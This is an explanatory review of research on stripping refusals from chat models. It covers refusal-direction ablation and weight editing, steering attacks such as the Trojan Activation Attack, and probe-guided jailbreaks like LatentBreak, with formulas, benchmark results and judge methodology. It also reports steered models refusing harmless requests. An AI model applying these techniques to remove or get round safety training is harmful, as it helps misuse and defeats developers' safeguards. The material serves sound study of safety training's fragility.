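# Removing Refusals by Editing a Model's Activations, Compared with Methods That Only Read Them

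## Refusal, activations and what an attacker can see or change

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as chatbots train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. This behaviour is called refusal, and much research on AI misuse is about ways around it. The most familiar way is to word the request cleverly. A prompt that gets past a model's restrictions is called a jailbreak.

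Two other families of methods work with a model's activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer. One family changes the activations while the model runs, which suppresses most refusals on many models. The other only reads them. Attackers do this to choose a prompt, and defenders do it to detect misuse. Comparing the two families requires some background, because they need different kinds of access to the model and researchers measure success in different ways.

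### How a chat model learns to refuse

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of internet text, and it acquires some abilities that its developer wants and some that the developer doesn't. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes two common next stages in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Developers first fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on a small set of good answers. Then people compare alternative answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that its answers score well with the second network. Either stage can teach the model to refuse harmful requests, the first if the good answers include polite refusals and the second if people prefer those refusals.

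In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and grouped them by type of safety training. The Qwen and Yi models were fine-tuned on examples, while the Gemma and Llama models were trained with preference optimisation. Unmodified models of both types refused nearly all the harmful requests in the test.

Training a model to refuse does not have to delete what it learned in pre-training. NIST warns that attackers can target the later training stages to recover capabilities that the developer meant to curb. On this view, the model still has the ability but has been trained to refuse to use it, so it makes sense to ask where in the model the refusal behaviour is located.

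### Activations and directions

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this process in a transformer, the design that most language models share. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it instead of overwriting it. They call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added.

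A layer makes two such additions. With xᵢ for the vector of the i-th token and mᵢ for the halfway result, they are

mᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = mᵢ + MLP(mᵢ)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each token separately. The equations omit some details, such as normalisation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Because each layer adds to the stream, its contribution stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it, so a change at one layer can affect everything after it.

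The residual stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers can't count on any one of these numbers to represent a concept such as French. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for directions, each a fixed mix of all the numbers. The common hypothesis is that a concept such as sentiment or truth corresponds to a direction, and that the activation extends further along it when the concept is more strongly present.

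In a toy example with three coordinates, the activation is (2, 1, 4) and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one. Multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results gives the activation's component along the direction, 1.2 + 0 + 3.2 = 4.4. A method that only reads activations stops here and leaves the model unchanged. A method that edits them subtracts 4.4 times the direction from the activation and passes the result, (−0.64, 1, 0.48), to the later layers in place of the original. The new vector has no component along the direction.

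Researchers find a candidate direction by running the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, averaging the activations for each set and subtracting one average from the other. To find candidates for the refusal direction, they use harmful requests in one set and harmless ones in the other. Arditi and colleagues take the activations at the marker tokens after the user's request, where the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its answer. The subtraction shows only that the two sets differ along some direction. To find out whether the model uses that difference, researchers have to change it and look at the output.

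### Four levels of access

What a person can do to a model depends on how much of it they can access, and four levels of access are worth distinguishing for refusal.

| Access | What the person alters | How long the change lasts | Which copy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in, text out | The prompt | For that conversation | The provider's copy, unmodified |
| Reading activations | Still only the prompt, with the activations as a guide | For that conversation, though anyone can reuse the prompt | An unmodified copy: the one under observation, or another that receives the same prompt |
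| Editing activations at run time | The vectors inside the running model | As long as the editing code runs; the stored model stays the same | The copy that the person is running, with the edit switched on |
| Changing weights | The stored parameters | Permanently, and in every further copy of the altered file | The altered copy |

The methods in the bottom two rows can produce the same answers. Arditi and colleagues show that removing a direction from every activation at run time is mathematically equivalent to altering the weights so that no part of the model writes along that direction. However, someone has to apply the run-time edit whenever the model runs, whereas an altered model can be shared as a file with people who know nothing about activations.

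Read access and write access are separate permissions, and a provider can grant either without the other, so the four rows are not strictly cumulative levels of access. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through a programming interface, or API, and NIST counts this as control over the model's parameters. These customers can change the weights without necessarily seeing them or the activations. A company could also show an outside tester the activations but allow no changes.

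### What "white-box" leaves out

The table has four rows, but the usual vocabulary has only three terms. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) give the standard definitions in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access means sending inputs and looking at outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens. White-box access is full access, including weights, activations, gradients (which measure how the output would shift if some number inside the model changed) and the ability to fine-tune. Activations therefore appear under both grey-box and white-box access, and white-box access covers both looking at the model and altering it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) apply the same terms, with the same overlap, to outside testing of new models in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI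 Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

Black-box has the most consistent meaning of the three terms. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it much as Casper and colleagues do, and defines a closed-weight model as one that people can reach only through an API or similar means. The meaning of grey-box varies more. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) use it in *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies of prompt security, to mean access to limited signals such as token probabilities. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to the logs, system prompts and tool records of a company that deploys somebody else's model, which does not let an investigator see any activations.

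The label "white-box jailbreak" causes trouble because it covers attacks that differ in what they change. Arditi and colleagues use it for their weight edit, which produces a different model. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a method that swaps words in a prompt for near-synonyms and uses the activations only to decide which swaps to keep. This method changes the prompt and leaves the developer's released model as it was.

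Some researchers distinguish changing a model's internals from only reading them. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, separate attacks on a model's input from tampering with its activations or weights. They link direct tampering to models that are open, have leaked, or can be fine-tuned through their provider. Hong and colleagues likewise split white-box attacks into those that modify the model and those that use internal signals to search for a prompt. They regard attacks at different access levels as distinct threats, and object to treating the more privileged ones as merely stronger prompting. NIST distinguishes what an attacker knows from what an attacker controls. In those terms, somebody who studies a downloaded model and then types a prompt has white-box knowledge but uses only ordinary query access.

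Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read and change its activations. A person who can switch refusal off this way might still use a read-only attack to find a prompt that gets past it, most likely because they want an answer from a different copy. An edit affects only the copy in which it was made, while a prompt can be pasted into any chatbot. NIST notes that some prompts found by optimisation on open-weight models also work on closed ones, so an attacker can use an open model to develop attacks on a closed one. Experiments would have to show whether prompts chosen by reading activations also transfer.

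### Counting refusals and successes

Two measures recur in this research. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a judge, usually another program, rates as fulfilled. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a common form of the attack success rate as the number of requests for which at least one of the allowed responses passes the judge, divided by the total number of requests.

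The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a response can be off-topic or gibberish, and so neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. This matters a great deal when success is measured by the simplest method, which searches each response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any response without them as a success. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 requests each and scored the results in several ways. One attack translates the request into a language that is scarce in training data and translates the reply back. Phrase matching counted 144 of its 150 replies as successes (96.0%), the highest rate of the eight attacks. A language model that scored the replies for substance counted 4 (2.7%), the lowest rate of the eight. The researchers reviewed 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back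 into English.

Phrase matching can also err in the other direction by missing a harmful answer that opens with a disclaimer, as Hong and colleagues point out. The first error is more worrying for activation edits, because an edit that wrecks a model will also stop it from saying "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues therefore report two scores, one from phrase matching and one from a separate safety classifier that labels each response safe or unsafe.

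Better judges assess the content of a response. The HarmBench judge is a language model fine-tuned to decide whether a response is an instance of a described harmful behaviour. StrongREJECT uses a rubric that gives a refusal a score of zero. Any other response gets one mark from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and another for how convincing it is, and these are converted to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula (specific + convincing − 2) / 8. A response with marks of 4 and 3 scores 0.625, which counts as a success under the cut-off of 0.5 that Nguyen and colleagues use.

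Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested how often six such judges agree with people, using two collections of responses with human labels. On the first collection, the HarmBench judge matched the human label 88.3% of the time and StrongREJECT 89.5%. The best judge, JADES, which breaks a request into sub-questions and scores each, reached 92.3%. The same team built JADES and that collection, which might have raised its score, but JADES also came first on the second collection, which another team built. The second collection leaves out plain refusals and is harder. More than a third of the responses in it that the JailbreakBench judge passed as jailbreaks were failures according to the human labels.

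Even a good judge's scores depend on which version of the request it is given. Hong and colleagues took saved responses to one attack that disguises the request and had the HarmBench judge score them twice. The judge counted 3% to 18% of the responses as successful attacks when given the original request, depending on the set-up, and 83% to 94% when given the disguised prompt. This distortion can affect results for any attack that rewrites prompts, including read-only attacks. LatentBreak's search checks responses against the original request, which is the stricter choice.

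The number of tries also matters. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no attack. Phrase matching counted at least one success for every request, and the StrongREJECT-style judge did so for half of them.

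Work on activations often uses two sets of test requests. HarmBench has a test set of 159 harmful requests, which it calls "standard behaviors", and JailbreakBench has 100 harmful instructions. Arditi and colleagues use JailbreakBench for their run-time edits and HarmBench for their weight edit. HarmBench's rules keep each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Arditi and colleagues note that this suits tests of hosted systems but not of open models, whose users can leave the system prompt out, so they report results both with and without it. Both test sets are small, so modest gaps between methods may be noise. If the requests are treated as a random sample, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way on HarmBench and ten on JailbreakBench.

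A benchmark can also go wrong in its choice of requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises an earlier evaluation that reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities, because "harmful" prompts in such tests are sometimes not harmful. Some models also answer harmful requests without any attack. Hong and colleagues tested Ministral-8B, a small open model, on a sample that deliberately included many requests that models tend to answer. It gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests. Across 16 prompt attacks the average fell to 24.8%, partly because the model could not make sense of the disguised requests.

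## The case that refusal can be edited out

In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the preview of their paper posted in April 2024, Arditi and colleagues describe first trying to trace refusal to individual parts of a model, such as particular attention heads. This gave them only a rough outline, so they looked instead at what those parts jointly write into the residual stream. They hypothesized that many kinds of harmful requests lead the model to write the same feature there, and that the model refuses once the feature is present.

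It follows that erasing the feature should stop the model refusing harmful requests, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on 13 open chat models and presented the results in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### From two averages to a direction

To look for the feature, they subtract averages in the way described earlier. At one layer and one token position, the difference is

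d = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

The length of d is the distance between the averages. Dividing d by its length gives r, a vector of length one that points in the same direction.

This calculation gives a different d for every layer and every token position at the end of the prompt, so a model with dozens of layers has many candidates. Arditi and colleagues test each candidate on a further set of requests and choose by its effect on the answers, rather than by how well it separates the two original sets. They look for a direction that suppresses refusal when removed, causes refusal when added, and otherwise changes the model's behaviour as little as possible. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) treats this choice by intervention as the standard for such work, but selects its own probe by correlation. It gives that shortfall as the main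 reason it reports what models do and makes no claim about the mechanism.

In the preview, the researchers chose the direction only for how well removing it suppressed refusal. The hypothesis therefore passed a real test when they found that the direction could also cause refusal.

### Adding and removing

Activation addition is the simpler of the two edits. At the one layer that d came from, it replaces the activation x of every token with

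x' = x + d

This moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. The preview used a close variant that sets each activation's component along r to its average value on harmful requests.

Directional ablation removes the component along r altogether:

x' = x − r(r·x)

Here r·x is the component of x along r. Suppose x = (3, 1, 2) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The component is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. Multiplying r by 2.6 gives (1.56, 2.08, 0), and subtracting that from x leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2). The new vector's component along r is 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0, so a second ablation would change nothing.

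The edit also destroys information. The activation (3.6, 1.8, 2) is x plus one unit of r. Its component along r is 3.6, and ablation also turns it into (1.44, −1.08, 2). The two activations differed only along r, so no later layer can distinguish them after ablation. Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer and every token because a later layer could otherwise write the component back.

Subtracting d also suppresses refusal, but the researchers prefer ablation because it changes harmless activations less. Suppose the component averages 5 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones. Subtraction moves every activation by 4 units, which lowers the harmful average to 1 but pushes the harmless average to −3, where the model's activations seldom lie. Ablation sets both averages to 0, so the harmless average moves by only 1. When Arditi and colleagues compared the methods, both suppressed refusal,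 but subtraction disturbed the model's handling of ordinary text more.

Even 0 is not quite the right target in this example, because harmless requests normally sit at 1. Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that the direction includes part of the harmless average, and that some later work treats that offset separately.

### The two-sided test

The removal test used the requests in JailbreakBench. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, but refusals became rare across the 13 models once the direction was ablated. The safety classifier labelled most of the answers unsafe, so the edit had not merely broken the models.

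In the preview, the researchers also ran the opposite test, using 128 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of harmless tasks. The models had refused almost none of these, but they refused most of them once the researchers added the direction at a single layer. One model declined to list five books on machine learning, saying that such a list would be unethical and potentially harmful.

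The models ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and came from four developers, so the result does not depend on one company's training recipe. Other researchers have also repeated the two-sided test on Google's Gemma 2 9B, which Arditi and colleagues had not used, and on a very small Qwen model (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, 2025, appendix).

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after removal | Harmless requests refused, before and after addition |
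|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 98%, then 0% | 2%, then 75% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85%, then 4% | 3%, then 68% |

Removal works better than addition in both models, but some attempts at removal have been less complete. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), ablating one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% and left refusals of benign requests at zero. The researchers chose the layer where harmful and benign requests were furthest apart along the direction. Arditi and colleagues avoid this kind of selection by correlation. That might be why some refusals remained, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

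Steering also works on mixture-of-experts models, a design that none of the original 13 models used. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that this routing did not interfere with a uniform edit in three open models. Steering a single expert recovered 78% of the full effect on average when the researchers chose the best location for it, and 54% when they used the same location as the full edit.

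### Cause and meaning

Removing the direction reduced refusals, and adding it caused them. Refusal therefore depends on something along this direction, and that something is enough to trigger it. Reading the activations could not have established this, because the direction might have reflected a difference in topic, vocabulary or tone that the model never used. In that case, neither edit would have affected refusal.

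This inference has limits, because a large enough vector can alter a model's output whatever its direction. A careful experiment therefore also adds a random vector of the same length. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) added a direction for harmfulness and counted how often a model reversed its judgment of a request. In Llama 3.1 8B, 23% of replies flipped at first, but none did in a test with matched vector lengths and the random control. The paper therefore bases its causal claim on a Qwen model, where 33% flipped. The refusal results are less open to this doubt. Adding the refusal direction produces fluent refusals that give moral reasons, which a random disturbance is unlikely to do, and removing it produces the opposite behaviour.

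"Refusal direction" is a convenient name, but the preview makes no claim about what the direction represents, and allows that it could be "harm", "danger" or something with no human name. The experiments can't determine which it is. A model might first detect that a request is harmful and then refuse on that basis, in which case removing either step would stop the refusal and artificially inducing either could cause one.

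Later work suggests that the two steps are separate. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* summarises a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens after it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. That is an angle of about 81 degrees, so the directions are nearly perpendicular. Arditi and colleagues take their activations after the instruction, so on this account they should capture refusal more than harmfulness.

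Evidence from base models, which have only been pre-trained, complicates that reading. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from a chat model and found that it already separated harmful from harmless requests in the corresponding base model. They suggest that safety training repurposes an existing feature, and a feature that exists before safety training seems more likely to represent harm than refusal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* computed a direction in the base model and removed it from the chat model. In Gemma 2 9B, this lowered refusals only from 98% to 87%. In the small Qwen model, it lowered them from 85% to 13%, but adding the same direction raised refusals of harmless requests only from 3% to 27%. Later training must therefore change the relevant direction at least somewhat, and by a good deal in Gemma.

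The test also does not show that the direction is unique. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several directions that all increase refusal. The preview does not explain how the model computes the direction from the words of a request, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal.

### Success on HarmBench, with and without a system prompt

Arditi and colleagues compared their weight edit with published jailbreaks on HarmBench's 159 standard behaviours. The table gives the attack success rate for two of the models and the number of behaviours each rate represents.

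| Edited model | Default system prompt kept | System prompt left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% (36) | 79.9% (127) |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% (126) | 74.8% (119) |

Noise could easily explain the small gap for Qwen but not the gap for Llama, and the larger Llama 2 models showed the same pattern. Meta's default system prompt includes lengthy instructions to avoid harmful and unethical content, while Qwen's only includes an instruction to be a helpful assistant. The edit probably removes the model's trained tendency to refuse but leaves it able to follow an instruction to refuse.

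The right-hand figures apply to someone who runs an edited model at home and can delete the system prompt, and the left-hand figures to a service that runs one behind a fixed system prompt. On Llama 2 at least, a system prompt of a few sentences restored much of the refusal behavior that the edit had removed.

### What else the edit changes

Arditi and colleagues tested whether removing refusal also damaged the model's general abilities. If it did, the edit would be of little use to an attacker, and it would be weak evidence that the model represents refusal separately from those abilities. They compared the edited and original models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions; ARC, which covers school science; and GSM8K, which consists of arithmetic word problems. In the largest model of each family, scores changed by at most about 1.5 points, and some rose.

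TruthfulQA was the exception. Its 817 questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, and a model scores well by not repeating them. All of these largest models scored 1 to 3.5 points lower after the edit. The researchers' explanation is that some of the question categories, such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, are close to topics that chat models refuse to discuss. A model that no longer refuses may also be more likely to answer as if a false premise were true. If that's right, the drop comes from removing refusal itself and isn't evidence of general damage to the model.

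Refusal is harder to edit out of reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or complying with its first word, but in a reasoning model the outcome can take shape anywhere in the chain of thought. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They had each model produce several chains of thought for the same prompt and several answers to each chain, then scored every answer for compliance from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the scores for one prompt had an average standard deviation of 0.045, compared with 0.003 among answers that followed the same chain of thought. The outcome was therefore nearly fixed once that model had written its reasoning.

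For each model, Yamaguchi and colleagues computed a direction from the prompts it consistently refused and those it consistently answered, then ablated that direction. Harmful compliance rose in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, so a score of 60 would drop to between 42 and 57. They conclude that refusal in these models is harder to separate from general ability with a single direction.

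Newer ordinary releases are not consistently harder to edit. Young applied several weight edits based on refusal directions, including the difference in means, to five pairs of older and newer open models. A classifier then counted refusals in the answers to 972 harmful prompts not used in the editing. Depending on the pair, the newer model retained between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than the older one after editing. Only the increase in the OLMo family, from the Allen Institute for AI, was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. In the Gemma family, the increase came from a set of prompts about malicious code, and the result reversed on the public test sets. The simplest edit failed on the newer Gemma model, which refused more often afterwards. The 2024 result has therefore held up better in some families than in others, and a single benchmark can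 give the wrong impression of which ones.

### One calculation, two threats

The run-time edit and the weight edit are equivalent because the residual stream is a sum. The stream's component along r is the sum of its parts' components along r, so removing that component from each part has the same effect as removing it from the total.

For example, suppose the earlier vector x = (3, 1, 2) arose when one layer added (2, 1, 0) to a starting vector of (1, 0, 2). The components of these two parts along the ablated direction are 2 and 0.6, which add up to 2.6. Ablating the parts separately gives (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (0.64, −0.48, 2). Their sum is (1.44, −1.08, 2), the same result as ablating x directly.

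Now consider how a layer produces what it adds. The last operation in each attention step or MLP multiplies some internal vector t by a matrix of weights W, and the product Wt goes into the stream. Ablating that output at run time gives

Wt − r(r·Wt)

The internal vector t can come outside the brackets, which leaves a new matrix times t:

W' = W − r(rᵀW)

where rᵀ is r written as a row. Anyone who stores W' in place of W gets the ablated output without touching the activations at all. If every matrix that writes to the stream receives the same treatment, including the one that supplies the starting vectors, then nothing in the model can write along r. Since the first layer then receives the same input under both edits, it computes the same output, and so does each layer after it. The two models give identical answers, apart from rounding.

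This proof assumes that each layer's output goes straight into the stream. Young notes that some newer designs normalise the output first, which can bring back part of the removed direction. Normalisation usually multiplies each coordinate by a separate number. Suppose a layer's output is (0.8, −0.6, 0), which has no component along r. If the multipliers are 1, 2 and 1, the vector that reaches the stream is (0.8, −1.2, 0), which has a component of −0.48 along r.

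The two edits produce the same answers, but they differ in who can use them and how they can be detected. A run-time edit needs special code in the software that runs the model, and whoever controls that software can switch the edit on or off for each request. The stored file doesn't change, so comparing it with the developer's copy would not reveal the edit. A weight edit does change the file, so the same comparison would reveal it. But the altered model runs in ordinary software, which is why edited models can spread as downloads.

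### Earlier attacks of the same kind

Steering a model through its activations was already an established idea. *Activation Addition* (2023) built its vectors from the difference between a pair of prompts and added them while the model ran. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference over many pairs of examples of a behaviour and its opposite. Their method could raise or lower Llama 2's tendency to pick a refusal in multiple-choice questions, but according to the preview by Arditi and colleagues, it did not get past refusals in free-form answers. Causing refusal, one half of the two-sided test, also had a precedent. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding a harmfulness direction made one model refuse harmless prompts 8 percentage points more often, and Arditi and colleagues therefore describe their own result on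 causing refusal as unsurprising.

Wang and Shu (2023), in *Trojan Activation Attack*, used steering explicitly as an attack. They recorded the difference between a chat model's activations and those of a model without safety training, averaged it over many prompts and added a multiple of it at one layer. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, refusals by the open model Vicuna 7B fell from 81.92% to 1.73%. Refusals by Llama 2 7B fell less, from 75.58% to 48.27%, while a known method that optimises a string of text to append to the prompt reduced them to 16%. Wang and Shu counted refusals by matching phrases, and warn that some answers were of little practical use. Their figures may therefore overstate how much harmful help the edited models gave.

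In their scenario, the attacker tampers with an open model and then offers it to the public through a website or an API, and the victims are the people who use it without knowing it was altered. This also differs from the case of someone who wants answers from a model at home. Either form of the edit would serve the attacker's purpose, but an edit inside the model avoids the extra work of hiding an altered prompt from the user.

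### The authors' view of the risk

Arditi and colleagues concluded that publishing their method does not substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights. In the preview, they give two reasons. Other researchers had already shown that a little further training on harmful examples cheaply undoes a chat model's safety training, so the new method was simpler but did not make anything newly possible. The developers of all the models in the study had also released the base versions, which never had the safety training.

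The second reason is weaker because a base model continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so getting useful answers from it takes more skill than asking an edited chat model. The first reason holds for a determined attacker, who would have fine-tuned the model anyway. It applies less to people who wouldn't have gone to that trouble, since the edit needs no training run and no examples of harmful answers.

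Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, writes in a later comment on the preview that he had expected anyone who really wanted a model without refusals to fine-tune one, and that he was wrong. People used the new method, he writes, because it was easier and cheaper, and because others wrote good tools and tutorials for it. He still thinks that open models without refusals would have been available without the method, and that its effect on risk was small.

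That judgment concerns the models of the time. The authors also present their result as a warning that safety training is fragile, and hope it will inform decisions about releasing the weights of more powerful models. An older, equally effective way to remove refusals would not be a reason to release a model that could do serious damage.

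## The case that reading the activations is enough

Editing activations doesn't help an attacker against a chatbot that somebody else runs. Some researchers argue that it is enough to read a model's activations, use them to find a prompt that the model will answer, and send that prompt to an unmodified copy.

### One classifier, two attacks

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, built one attack of each kind from the same starting point. They ran models on malicious and safe instructions and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, to tell the two apart. For an activation e, the probe computes

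P(malicious) = sigmoid(w·e + b)

where w is a direction, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In Llama 2 and Vicuna, the probe's accuracy on new instructions passed 95% about a third of the way through the layers. It was much lower in Alpaca, a model without safety training.

Suppose the probe has weights w = (0.6, 0.8) and bias b = −2. The activation (3, 4) scores 1.8 + 3.2 − 2 = 3, which is a probability of about 0.95. Someone with write access can lower this score with the smallest possible change by moving the activation in the direction of −w. Moving it three units gives (1.2, 1.6), where the score is 0 and the probability is 0.5, and moving it further lowers both. Someone who can only supply text can't set the activation directly, so they have to try prompts, look at the resulting activations, and favour the prompts that get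 lower malice scores from the probe.

On Llama 2 7B, the edit drew useful answers to 92% of 50 AdvBench requests and 96% of 50 StrongREJECT requests, as judged by GPT-4. The probe-guided prompts did so for 44% and 40%. About half of the answers to these prompts had flaws such as repetition, compared with 2% and 10% with the edit. Still, older prompt attacks in the same test drew useful answers to only 8% to 16% of requests, so the probe seemed to be a good guide. Xu and colleagues could also try their prompts on GPT-4, whose activations they could neither see nor change.

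### Choosing words by their effect inside the model

Mura and colleagues developed the reading half of this idea into LatentBreak, a word-swapping attack. It favours wordings that keep the same meaning and bring the activation closer to the average for harmless requests.

The table gives the attack success rate, before any filtering of prompts, for seven of the 13 open models tested on HarmBench's 159 standard behaviours.

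| Model | No attack | LatentBreak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 43.4% | 87.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0% | 75.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.0% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 8.8% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 28.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.6% | 10.7% |

The Llama 3 figure is less reliable than it looks, because an appendix to the same paper gives a mean of 19.5% over three runs. The attack succeeded on 6% to 24% of requests to three other models that their developers had trained specifically to resist jailbreaks.

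Without a filter in place, some attacks that never look at activations succeeded more often than LatentBreak. SAA, which joins a long template to a string of text chosen using the model's output probabilities, had a success rate of 91.2% on Llama 3 8B and 57.9% on Llama 2 7B. Mura and colleagues then added a filter that blocks prompts containing a stretch of improbable text, set to stop only 0.5% of harmless prompts. SAA's success rate fell to zero on both models. LatentBreak still succeeded 23.9% of the time on Llama 3 and 8.2% on Llama 2, because its prompts are short and read more or less like ordinary English. The case for LatentBreak is therefore strongest where a provider screens prompts in this way.

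### What changes when the product is text

LatentBreak produces a prompt that an attacker can send to a copy of the model they don't control, and it leaves no altered file for anyone to find. The attacker still needs read access to some model to find the prompt, which Mura and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. If the target is an open-weight model hosted by a company, the attacker can download the same weights, search for a prompt on their own machine and send it to the company's copy, although the company's system prompt and filters may still stop the request. If the target is a closed model, the attacker has to search on a different model and hope that the prompt also works on the target.

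A refusal direction also has to be computed only once, and is then used for every request the edited model receives. LatentBreak has to run a new search for each request, because its output is a rewording of that request.

### A rough comparison with the edit

Arditi and colleagues tested their weight edit on the same 159 requests. Both teams used HarmBench's judge and each model's default system prompt, and two models appear in both studies.

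| Model | LatentBreak study: no attack, then attack | Weight-edit study: no attack, then edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0%, then 10.7% | 0.0%, then 22.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 43.4%, then 87.4% | 7.0%, then 79.2% |

On Llama 2, the edit succeeded on 36 requests and LatentBreak on 17, a larger difference than sampling noise would easily explain. LatentBreak's apparent eight-point lead on Qwen is weak evidence that it works better there, because the two studies' baselines differ by 36 points. With no attack, the same unmodified model fulfilled 43.4% of the requests in one study and 7.0% in the other, so the two set-ups must differ in some way that matters.

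One crude correction is to leave out the requests that the model fulfilled without an attack. LatentBreak then gained 44.0 of the remaining 56.6 percentage points, and the edit gained 72.2 of the remaining 93.0, which is 78% in both cases. This assumes that the model still fulfilled all of the omitted requests when attacked, and that the remaining requests were equally hard in both studies, which they may not have been. At most, the result suggests that the two attacks were about equally effective on Qwen.

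Two other differences affect the comparison in opposite ways. LatentBreak checks the model's answers during its search and stops when the HarmBench judge accepts one, whereas the edited model got a single answer per request. The same judge also supplied the final score, so any answer it wrongly accepted during the search counts as a success. However, the edit did far better on Llama 2 without the system prompt, and LatentBreak has no corresponding figure.

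### How much the reading contributes

A high success rate doesn't show that reading the activations helped, because someone who rewords a request many times and tries each version may eventually get an answer without reading them.

Mura and colleagues addressed this with a variant that makes the same kind of word substitutions but is guided by the model's output, favouring words that make an agreeable opening more probable. On 50 AdvBench requests, guidance from activations succeeded more often on all seven models tested, including Gemma 7B (54% to 8%), Qwen 7B (80% to 50%) and Llama 3 8B (16% to 0%). The comparison may somewhat overstate the advantage of using activations, because the researchers chose which layer to read partly by the attack's success on 50 AdvBench requests. However, this seems unlikely to explain the 46-point gap on Gemma 7B.

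Another of their findings doesn't fit well with the idea that LatentBreak succeeds by making a harmful request look harmless inside the model. If it does, the successful prompts should end up near the harmless ones, but in plots of Mistral's and Qwen's activations they barely moved. Prompts from three other attacks, none of which targets the activations, moved much further and formed tight clusters close to the harmless region. The researchers call this analysis preliminary. A plot also reduces thousands of dimensions to a few, so it could hide a small movement that affects the model's behavior.

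In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test. Their attacker, too, may read activations but not change weights. They first tested how early a likely refusal can be predicted from a model's activations. They trained probes at every layer of three open models on about 10,000 prompts, half of a kind that models refuse and half benign. The best probes in the first half of each model classified new prompts with 99.2% to 99.5% accuracy, so the information is available well before the model writes its first word.

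It is less clear that the information is about refusal. The labels record the kind of prompt, not whether the model refused it, so a probe could score well by recognising harmful subject matter. Collu and colleagues concede that models differ in what they refuse, and that this may have helped the early layers score highly. They also chose the best layers after seeing the test results. They acknowledge that an accurate probe does not prove that the model uses what the probe found.

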